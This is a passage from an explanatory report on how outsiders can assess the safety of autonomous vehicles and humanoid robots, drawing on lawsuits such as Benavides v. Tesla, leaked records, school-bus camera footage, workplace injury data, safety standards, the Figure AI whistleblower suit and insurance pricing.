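Some tests are designed to embarrass a company. In 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, published video of a Tesla hitting a child-sized mannequin. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs a company that sells software to carmakers. Tesla demanded that the campaign take down its videos, and Tesla's supporters questioned whether FSD had been working normally. O'Dowd's motives are a good reason to ask for the unedited footage, proof that FSD was on, and the number of attempts, though they don't make the video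 false.

An honest test can also mislead. In 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober showed a Tesla driving through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car was using Autopilot, not FSD, and hardly any driver will meet such a wall. The video did show that cameras can be fooled, which is worth following up with tests of more realistic hazards such as fog.

The law restricts outside tests as well. A tester who stages a hazard on an open road may endanger other people and break traffic law, which is why Dongchedi needed a closed highway. The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for it, and can't let a dangerous mistake continue just to observe the result. US copyright law limits bypassing the digital locks on a car's software. It exempts good-faith security research, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers running the software in a simulator to test how well it drives.

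Companies can add their own restrictions. In 2021 NHTSA questioned Tesla about agreements that reportedly discouraged early FSD users from sharing bad experiences, and a robotaxi company can close a passenger's account. These barriers mostly obstruct the large tests that could show a vehicle is safe. Testers can still discover that a car is unsafe by buying one and running it toward a foam dummy on a closed road.

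## Evidence from lawsuits, insiders and bystanders

An outside tester can see a car make a mistake but usually has no access to what its software perceived. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over records of this. Employees, school districts, reporters and legislators can also reveal facts that the company hasn't published, though each sees only part of what goes wrong.

### How a lawsuit gets at the data

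In US civil cases, the two sides exchange evidence before trial in a process called discovery. An injured person's lawyers can demand documents and data, question engineers under oath, and have their own experts examine the vehicle. They can also ask the company to admit specific facts. If the company disobeys an order to produce evidence, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, treat a disputed fact as proved or, in extreme cases, rule against the company without a trial.

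The vehicle's own computers may hold the best evidence, but they can be lost with the wreck. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson warns Tesla owners that their insurer will probably write the car off after a serious crash. He advises them to ask the insurer to keep the car until someone has worked out what happened.

### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

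The case that led to the $243 million verdict against Tesla depended partly on a computer that the police had kept. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV, and Benavides Leon died.

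When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally combines the Autopilot data into a single file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what Autopilot detected and commanded. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla produced front-camera footage and some logs, but maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot.

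The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened next. Tesla said it had searched its servers using two identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car hadn't sent the file. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla inspected them that October and recovered more log data, but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire file and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted it had held the data from the start.

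The recovery was not especially hard. A hacker known as greentheonly found key data within minutes while sitting in a Starbucks near Miami airport with a copy of the computer's contents, according to the *Washington Post* account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025).

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) treats Tesla's conduct as a deliberate cover-up. It cites a police investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request for data. Tesla then sent him call logs and an owner's manual, and a Tesla technician later told him the data on the computer were corrupted.

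Judge Beth Bloom had considered the accusation of concealment in April 2025, three months before the trial, and was not persuaded that Tesla had willfully withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Her finding deserves more weight than Electrek's headline, but it doesn't prove that Tesla acted in good faith. The plaintiffs had asked her to rule against Tesla without a trial, which requires exceptionally strong proof of bad faith.

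Even on the most charitable interpretation, Tesla told a court that it didn't have data that were on its own servers. When a company tells the police or a regulator that it found no record, an assessor should ask where the company looked.

### What the trial revealed

According to Electrek, the recovered data showed that Autopilot was steering, that the driver had not braked, and that the car gave no "Take Over Immediately" alert. The car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, but Autopilot stayed on.

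The plaintiffs also contended that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would take nearly four seconds to cover that distance, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about half the distance. But a system can detect an object without recognizing it as a hazard, and the SUV was parked off the road. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats. The brief emphasizes that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

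Other evidence concerned what Tesla knew about inattentive drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" (lockouts for ignoring the system's warnings) in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla also admitted in discovery that it knew of eight other crashes in which the driver was inattentive and automatic steering was on.

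In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal.

The verdict is less useful to an assessor than the exhibits. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. As Tesla (2025) pointed out in its motion for a new trial, nobody can tell which argument the jury accepted. Tesla also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had dwelt on its handling of the data to inflame the jury. That is plausible and, if true, the size of the award partly reflects the jury's anger about the missing file.

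Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

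### How courts and settlements hide evidence again

Before handing over sensitive material, a company usually asks the judge for a protective order, which stops the other side from sharing the material. The plaintiffs' experts can then study trade secrets, but the public sees the evidence only if someone files it openly or presents it at trial. Sealed documents can become public later, so old case files are worth checking again. Bloom's order on the missing snapshot is headed "sealed", but anyone can now read it on a government website.

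Settlements keep even more evidence from the public, because they end the case before trial and often require the parties to stay silent. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer in Benavides. If it had accepted, the public would probably know much less about the snapshot.

A company can also delay handing over evidence. CleanTechnica (2025) describes a separate Florida case in which the court ordered Tesla in September and November 2023 to produce test records. Tesla delivered 123,000 pages of reports, photos and videos on 25 July 2025, four days before a hearing on the matter. The judge found that Tesla had acted willfully or with deliberate disregard for the orders. Electrek's article on the appeal mistakenly attributes this finding to Benavides, where the judge had found only negligence. Anyone citing a sanction should check the case number and whether a judge has ruled. Law360's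 *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, for instance, describes only a family's request for sanctions over withheld records of underbody impact tests.

Cases that reach a verdict are a skewed sample of crashes because lawyers prefer clients with severe injuries and companies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. Searching court dockets for every complaint against the company gives a broader sample, though a complaint contains only allegations.

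### Europe's penalty for withholding evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it riskier for a company to refuse to disclose evidence in a lawsuit. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

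The company can try to rebut the presumption. The injured person must also prove the harm and, normally, that the defect caused it. A court can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

For example, a pedestrian hit by a car might have a video showing that it never slowed down. Under the directive, the manufacturer would have to produce its own record of the crash or face a presumption that the car was defective. But a company could say, as Tesla did in Benavides, that it had searched and found nothing. The presumption would be hard to use until someone proved that the record existed, so preserving the car's computers will matter in Europe too.

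The directive helps only people who sue, and it doesn't require companies to publish anything. Cars already on the market generally stay under the 1985 rules, so it may be years before courts decide many cases under the new ones. An assessor reading those judgments should check whether the court found a defect or presumed one because the company withheld evidence, since in the second case the product may have been sound.

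### Public-records requests

Companies also give safety documents to agencies when they apply for permits. Anyone can request copies, though the company may sue to stop their release. In January 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to keep parts of its permit file private, after someone requested the file and challenged Waymo's redactions. The disputed material covered how Waymo's cars handle emergencies, what they do when they are about to leave their operational design domain (ODD), and some of its crashes. Waymo argued that competitors could exploit the material. The next month a Sacramento judge blocked the release.

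Waymo sued to protect trade secrets even though it publishes more about its crash record than any of its rivals, so such a suit is poor evidence that a company is hiding bad results. The company may only want to hide its methods. The suit does show that requesting an entire permit file can lead to a dispute over engineering details. A narrower request for mileage, dates of failures or letters from the regulator gives the company less to call a trade secret.

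Requesters also tend to ask about companies already in the news. Requesting the same document for every permit holder corrects for this bias and shows which companies redact information that others release.

### The Tesla Files

Employees can see problems that never reach a regulator. In May 2023 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* began publishing stories from the "Tesla Files", about 100 gigabytes of internal data from a whistleblower. Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla service technician in Norway, later identified himself as the source. The files covered 2015 to March 2022 and included more than 2,400 customer complaints of unintended acceleration, more than 1,500 complaints of braking problems, and records of over 1,000 crashes. They also contained instructions for staff to give customers some technical findings only by word of mouth.

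Tesla blamed a disgruntled former employee for the leak. A leaker's motives can affect which files they copy, and even an honest leaker can copy only the files they have access to. The leaked files recorded complaints, not confirmed defects, and Tesla had sold millions of cars by 2022, so the complaint totals can't show whether its cars were worse than other companies' cars.

Corroborating a leak means checking that the files are genuine and that their contents are true. *Handelsblatt* asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology to examine the data, and the institute found no reason to doubt that they came from Tesla's systems. Tesla later notified more than 75,000 people that the leak had exposed their personal data, which is strong confirmation that the files are genuine. The reporters also contacted customers named in the files, which was a partial check on the contents.

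The leaked files can also be checked against the federal crash data. NHTSA's Standing General Order took effect in mid-2021, so the two sources overlap by about nine months. Any crash in the leaked files from those months that Tesla had to report should also appear in the federal data. If several were missing, that would be evidence of underreporting.

Some insiders go to court instead, as Figure AI's former head of product safety did in 2025. Their lawsuits put specific allegations on record, but the plaintiffs have a financial stake in the outcome.

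### What Austin's school buses recorded

Other people's cameras can record failures that cause no crash and so never enter the federal crash file. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and buses in Austin carry cameras to record those who don't. By 20 November 2025, the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August.

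NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Austin footage showed that the Atlanta incident was not isolated. Waymo told the district that it had updated its software, but the district recorded more violations. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. In December Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles.

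The recall did not fully solve the problem. Austin's cameras caught several more illegal passes, and the total had exceeded 20 by January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. Without the cameras, outsiders might have taken the recall as proof that the problem was fixed.

The count still doesn't give a failure rate, because the district reported the violations but not how many times Waymo cars stopped correctly. The district also noted that about 98% of drivers who receive one ticket never get another, and suggested that Waymo's software wasn't learning. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since one person may meet a stopped bus a few times a month while a fleet meets them far more often. A better test would count every encounter in a sample of all the footage and compare the share of Waymo cars that failed to stop with the share of human drivers that did. Assessors should also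 look for cameras in other cities, because a district without them could have the same problem and not know.

### What reaches the press

News stories often provide the first sign of trouble, but they are a poor way to track risk over time. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 75 automated-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm linked to AI. They compared the monthly counts since 2019 with the collision reports that California requires from companies.

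The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship). Incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the database, but shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", and found that the two sources' phases matched in only 15% of months, little better than chance. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the press data had no incidents in 46 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those months could never match. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The paper also counts 85 months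 in a period that contains 74, so its exact percentages may be unreliable.

A low correlation also doesn't mean that reporters missed the serious crashes, because California's reports include many minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The press favors deaths, famous companies and good video, so a little-known startup may get no coverage for a crash that would make headlines if a Tesla were involved.

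Abraham and colleagues learned more from reading the news stories than from counting them. They could identify from the stories alone when Waymo and Cruise began or expanded operations in California and when Cruise stopped. This was an easy test because they already knew that history, but the approach is sensible. An assessor can use the press to find out where a company operates and what has gone wrong, then look up each incident in official records.

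### What companies refused to tell a senator

Legislators can put the same question to every company at once. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven developers, including Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, about their remote operators. Their answers included some useful details, such as Tesla's speed limits for remote driving, but all seven refused to say how often their vehicles needed remote help. A passenger may not be able to tell whether a car needs help once a month or every ten minutes.

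Staffing figures can put a rough ceiling on how much remote help each car receives. Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any one time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. If every car was on the road and the agents were never idle, each car could receive an average of 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. That is too little for constant supervision but enough for several short requests an hour. The ceiling would be higher if many cars were parked.

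Legislators tend to ask about whatever has just made news. Companies can choose which questions to answer, because a letter from one senator doesn't have the force of a subpoena. An assessor can check their replies against crash narratives that mention remote operators and, if California publishes them, the new reports on immobilized vehicles. If every company refuses to answer the same question, an assessor can't tell from the refusals which one has the most to hide.

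## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

School-bus cameras have recorded Waymo's cars breaking the law, but hardly anyone outside a warehouse will see a robot fall over inside it. Robots have no license plates for volunteers to log, and most people who see them fail work for the maker or its customers. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers only public roads, and robot makers have no equivalent duty to report every serious incident. No US agency publishes how many humanoid robots are in use or how many hours they work.

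An assessor therefore tends to lack both the incident count and the hours of operation needed to calculate an incident rate. Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots valued at $39 billion, has published few deployment numbers, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). It has announced that its Figure 02 robots spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. One robot working 40-hour weeks for that long would run for about 1,900 hours. If it hurt nobody, then by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as one injury every 630 hours. American factories record roughly one injury for every 70,000 hours their employees work, so an injury-free trial of that size couldn't rule out a robot 100 times more dangerous than ordinary factory work.

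### How a humanoid can hurt someone

A two-legged robot can fall on a person, and cutting its power may cause the fall, as Agility found with Digit. If a robot 1.7 meters tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second (16 mph). This speed is √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. Real robots bend at the knees and may fall more slowly.

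Engineers sort emergency stops into categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, so a balancing robot falls. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a safe position, such as a crouch, before cutting the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on so that the robot can keep standing. Category 1 and 2 stops rely on working software and sensors, but a failure in those systems may be the reason someone is pressing the button.

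A robot's arm can also hit people. A common model treats the body as a spring, which gives a peak force of *F* = *v*√(*μk*), where *v* is the impact speed, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* is the product of the two colliding masses divided by their sum. With a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimeter, a 4 kg robot forearm hitting a 4.4 kg head would produce about 560 newtons at 1 meter per second and about 2,200 at 4 meters per second. A maker can reduce the force by slowing the arm, lightening it or padding it. But a person trapped against a wall can't move away, so even a slow arm can crush them if the motors keep pushing.

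Humanoids usually run on lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and burn after damage or an internal fault. An emergency stop doesn't remove the energy stored in the cells. Shipping rules require battery makers to provide a summary of tests for hazards such as vibration and short circuits, so even a secretive robot maker should be able to give customers this summary. It shows that the battery is fit to transport but doesn't establish that it will survive repeated falls.

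Older industrial robots repeat movements that a person programmed. Many humanoids instead use neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movement, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do. In September 2026 Figure said its software had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained. The completion rate doesn't show whether the robot failed the other 183 trials harmlessly, for example by freezing in front of a dishwasher, or dangerously, for example by dropping a pan of boiling water. Even if none of the 420 trials endangered anyone, the true rate could be as high as one dangerous event in 140 chores, or about one a month in a home where the robot did five chores a day.

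### Searching the workplace records

In the United States, the employer, not the robot's maker, has to report a workplace injury. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) maintains or oversees most of the useful records.

| Record | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury reports | Injuries that led to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | Deaths, lesser injuries, near misses |
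| OSHA's accident search | Deaths and other accidents that inspectors investigated | Anything without an inspection |
| Employers' injury logs | Work injuries that needed more than first aid | Near misses, and many small workplaces |
| Workers' compensation claims | Injuries for which a worker claimed medical costs or lost pay | Near misses; the individual claims are rarely public |

Employers must report a severe injury within 24 hours, according to OSHA's review of reports from 2015 to 2021. OSHA tracks deaths in a separate database, according to its *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports*, so an assessor has to search both. Under the reporting rule, employers must give their name, the place and a short description of what happened, but they don't have to say who made the machine.

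It is better to start with the maker's customers than with the maker. Press releases often name these customers, so an assessor can list their sites, search OSHA's public severe injury file for each one, and read every description that mentions a robot. The file covers only workplaces under federal OSHA, and more than 20 states run their own programs, including South Carolina, where Figure's robots worked for BMW, and California, where Figure has its headquarters. An injury at either site would be missing from the file, so an assessor would have to ask the state agency.

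Keyword searches also return irrelevant cases. The first entries for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include one about a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another about a worker who died of natural causes. Investigators at a Washington State program on workplace deaths also rely on keywords, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Reports from such investigations are much more detailed than OSHA's summaries, and CDC's *Robotics in the Workplace* explains how to find them in CDC's online library.

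Injury logs are the best source for a particular workplace. Since 2024, larger workplaces in certain industries have had to send OSHA the details of each injury, and OSHA publishes much of this information. Employees can also ask their employer for the log. The annual summary gives the total hours people worked at the site, so readers can calculate an injury rate for the site, but they can't calculate one for the robot because nobody records its hours.

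### What the injury studies found

The broadest US study of robot deaths is *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), by a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency. Layne searched restricted federal records for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", read each match, and found 41 deaths. In 34 of them the robot was stationary, and at least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

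There were 19 US deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Robots may have become safer, but we can't calculate a death rate by comparing US deaths with global installations. Layne also thinks the search missed some deaths, because the records had no separate code for robots and some descriptions were too short to identify one. The agency that compiles the records removes brand names, so even researchers with special access can't link a death to a manufacturer.

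*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 77 nonfatal robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly fracturing legs and feet. The researchers called for more structured and detailed descriptions in the reports.

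These findings are of little use for judging humanoids, which had barely reached workplaces when the data ended. The usual protections may not work for them. Layne recommends keeping people out of the robot's fenced area, and completely shutting off and locking out its power before unusual work. A humanoid that walks around a warehouse has no fence, and if it is standing when someone shuts off its power, it may fall on them.

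In an older case, a laser-guided forklift started moving again and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it. People will probably approach stalled humanoid robots in the same way.

Compensation claims give a different picture because they include less serious injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, about 76% of claims involved robotic arms made to work with people in a shared space. That share is surprisingly high, given that such robots were not yet common when the period began, so the researchers may have used a broad definition. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, some of which may have had little to do with the robot.

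Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. In *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*, the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, describes a study that linked an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers to 12 fewer injuries per 1,000 full-time workers. The study found no effect on more severe injuries. An employer should therefore compare a new robot's risks with those of the job it replaces. A humanoid that occasionally bruises someone might still be safer than having workers lift heavy boxes all day, but its maker would need to supply the data to show this.

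### Complaints about robots at home

If a home robot falls on a child, workplace records don't cover the injury. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles such cases, and anyone can submit a report of harm to its public database, SaferProducts. The report must name the manufacturer or the company that sold the product under its own label. The CPSC sends the report to that company and normally publishes it about ten business days later, with any comments the company wants included. The company can object that the report is inaccurate or reveals a trade secret.

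Before releasing other information that would identify a manufacturer, the CPSC must usually notify the company and give it time to comment, and must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is fair and accurate. Companies must tell the CPSC about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but the agency generally has to keep those reports confidential unless it takes formal action, agrees on a remedy with the company or finds an urgent danger. A records request for a robot maker's own defect reports is therefore likely to fail until there is a recall.

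A false complaint could ruin a small company, which is a good argument for these limits. But they also mean that the CPSC may have received reports about a product even when a search finds none. For a home robot with a few hundred users, an empty result probably shows only that nobody has filed a public report.

### What the safety standards cover

A safety standard sets out which hazards a maker should deal with and how to check that it has done so. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation, and require measures such as a risk assessment, reliable stop functions and limits on the robot's speed or force where people share its space. The 2025 edition also covers cyberattacks that could make a robot unsafe.

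None of the finished standards fully covers a humanoid robot in a factory. ISO explained in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.

| Standard | What it covers | A humanoid in a factory? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Partly: not the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | No: it excludes balancing robots |
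| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industry, including in homes | No |
| ISO 26058-1 (working draft) | Other industrial mobile robots | No: it excludes balancing robots |
| ISO 25785-1 (committee draft) | Industrial robots that balance themselves | Yes, once finished |

The future standard ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier helping to write the standard, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028. It will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out, which excludes shops and homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, so the maker of a remotely steered humanoid could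 argue that the standard doesn't apply.

Until then, a claim that a humanoid "complies with ISO 10218" is limited, because it may be true of the arms but not cover the legs.

Evidence that a robot meets a safety standard is rarely public. Even reading the requirements costs money, because ISO sells its standards. In the United States these standards are generally voluntary, and a maker can declare that its robot meets one without an outside check. If a testing laboratory has issued a certificate, the public may be able to look it up, but the maker usually keeps the test report private. A buyer should ask for the report, because a certificate may cover only one component, such as the battery or the emergency stop.

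From 20 January 2027, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation will require makers to assess a machine's risks, compile a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity before selling it. Makers can do all this themselves for most machines, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A robot that learned to walk by machine learning but has a conventional emergency stop may therefore avoid outside assessment.

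The public won't see the technical file, although authorities can demand it. The buyer gets the instructions and the declaration, which should list the standards the maker applied. If a humanoid's declaration lists only ISO 10218, the buyer should ask how the maker dealt with falls. The regulation also requires a log of updates to safety software, which authorities can access for five years after each update. A log like this would have helped NHTSA investigate how Teslas perform in low visibility.

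DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard too. But if it isn't finished until mid-2028, makers of balancing robots will have to comply with the regulation for about 18 months before a standard for those robots is ready.

China is moving toward mandatory rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan that includes unique identifiers for robots. Xinhua also reported that in December 2026 the industry ministry asked for comments on plans to write mandatory standards for humanoids, including on mechanical and electrical safety. One would require each robot to have a code that nobody can alter. Such a code could serve some of the purposes of a license plate, but only if accident reports include it and outsiders can search them. The ministry is still consulting on whether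 to draft these standards, so they do not yet provide evidence about any robot on sale.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed public allegations about a humanoid robot's safety come from Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could seriously injure people.

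Gruendel says he ran impact tests on a Figure 02 robot. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports Gruendel's claim that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with 20 times the force that causes pain. He estimated that it could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. According to the suit, Figure's chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

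If these measurements are accurate, the robot should not work within reach of people without a reliable limit on its speed or force. But press accounts don't specify which part of the robot struck the sensor, how fast it was moving or what it weighed. Impact force depends on these details, so a robot that can break bones at full speed may be much less dangerous at a tenth of that speed. Figure could answer the allegation by publishing the measurements and showing what keeps the robot from reaching dangerous speeds near people.

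The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG. This may be the most important allegation for an assessor because, if it is true, Figure could not have known how often its robots nearly hurt someone. A statement that it had recorded no such incidents would therefore have been no evidence of safety.

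Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. According to DDG, the complaint says Figure gave him a different reason, a "change in direction". Both reasons could be true, but his lawyers will surely point out the difference. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that Gruendel publicly praised Figure's approach to safety in June 2025. That weakens any claim that he was always alarmed, but it fits his account that Figure abandoned its safety plan later that summer.

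According to Modern Robotics, none of the claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026. A verdict might not show whether the robot is safe. California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, so Gruendel could win without proving that the robot can fracture a skull. Figure could win by showing that it fired him for another reason, even if his measurements were right.

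The evidence is also getting old. Figure now builds the Figure 03, which has softer coverings, and in September 2026 it melted down most of its remaining Figure 02s, reportedly to protect its hardware designs. There is no public sign that it did so because of the lawsuit, and it may have kept some robots as evidence. But an outside expert would need one of the Figure 02s that are left to repeat Gruendel's tests.

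### Examining robots that anyone can buy

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells humanoid and four-legged robots on the open market, so researchers can take one apart without the company's permission. In 2025, security researchers reported that one of Unitree's older four-legged models contained an undocumented service that allowed remote access. Later that year, researchers found a weakness in the wireless setup of several models that could let someone nearby take control of a robot. A study by the security firm Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent data to outside servers without notifying the user. In September 2025, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems it knew about.

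A security flaw becomes a safety problem when an intruder can move the machine or disable its protections. These studies gave strong evidence that particular Unitree robots had flaws, because other researchers could buy the same model and check. The studies did not measure how hard the robots hit or how often they fall, and they can't show that Unitree is worse than a company whose robots no outsider has examined.

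*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity or standards.

A laboratory that buys a robot could also measure its impact force, press its emergency stop while the robot is in different positions, and see what it does when it loses its network connection. No independent program appears to publish regular safety ratings for humanoids as IIHS and Euro NCAP do for cars. Modern Robotics points out that nobody outside Figure has tested the company's home demonstrations. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, expects to lease any home robots, and a lease could forbid customers from opening the robot or lending it to a laboratory, so the contract is worth reading before anyone plans a test.

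### Questions for a maker that publishes nothing

A workplace buyer has more leverage than most outsiders because it can refuse to sign a contract. A safety inspector can go further and require the employer to produce records. Both can ask the maker or the employer these questions.

1. Which hardware and software versions does your safety evidence cover, and are they the ones you are delivering?
2. How many hours have these robots worked near people, and how many falls, injuries and near misses have you recorded? Who decides what counts as a near miss? "None" is a poor answer if the maker has no system for recording them.
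3. What does the robot do when someone presses the emergency stop, the battery runs out or the network fails? Ask for a demonstration while the robot is walking and carrying its heaviest permitted load.
4. What is the greatest force the robot can apply to a head, a chest and a hand? Ask for the measurements, the speed and who made them, and ask what would happen if the limit on speed or force failed.
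5. Which protections depend on a neural network? If the same network both moves the robot and detects people, a single error could defeat both.
6. How does a worker make the robot safe before clearing a jam or picking it up after a fall? The answer should include a way to support it before cutting the power.
7. Which standards does the robot meet, in which editions, and may we read the full test reports? Ask specifically about balance and falls.
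8. Who can connect to the robot remotely, and can you update it without our consent? An update could make the buyer's own risk assessment obsolete overnight.
9. After an accident, may we keep the robot and its data and share them with an inspector? A maker that insists on taking the robot back first would control most of the evidence.

If the maker won't answer the question about force, the employer should assume the robot can break bones and should keep it behind a fence. Fencing it off removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid, so a maker that wants the sale has a strong incentive to produce the measurements.

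## How insurers price a developer that shares no data

An insurer asked to cover an unfamiliar robot must set a price or decline the business. The price depends on how often people will make claims, how much the average claim will cost, and how likely a very large loss is. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 4 claims per million miles, at an average cost of $20,000. The insurer should expect to pay $80,000 per million miles, or 8 cents a mile. If the fleet also causes one $100 million loss every 2 billion miles, that adds 5 cents a mile. A young company's claims record can help the insurer estimate the cost of ordinary claims, but it will almost certainly not include a loss as rare as the $100 million one.

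### One fault in every vehicle

Every vehicle in a self-driving fleet may run the same code, so a fault that causes one crash could cause others across the fleet. With human drivers, one driver's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to crash.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer should expect ten claims a year, and would see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If instead the cars never crash individually, but each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update makes all of them crash, the average is still ten claims a year. But on average, one year in 100 would have 1,000 claims and the rest would have none, so the fleet would have about a 90% chance of going a decade without a claim.

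The blackout that stalled Waymo's cars across San Francisco in December 2025 was a mild example. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*, the combination of dark traffic lights, extra pedestrians and other struggling robotaxis overloaded Waymo's software. A thousand human drivers would have reacted in many different ways.

Past claims are therefore weak evidence about shared faults, and an insurer has to ask how the developer releases software. If the developer sends each update to 5% of a 1,000-car fleet first and can quickly reverse it, a bad update might affect 50 cars instead of all 1,000. If the developer won't describe its release process, the insurer has to assume the larger number.

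### What a claims record can show

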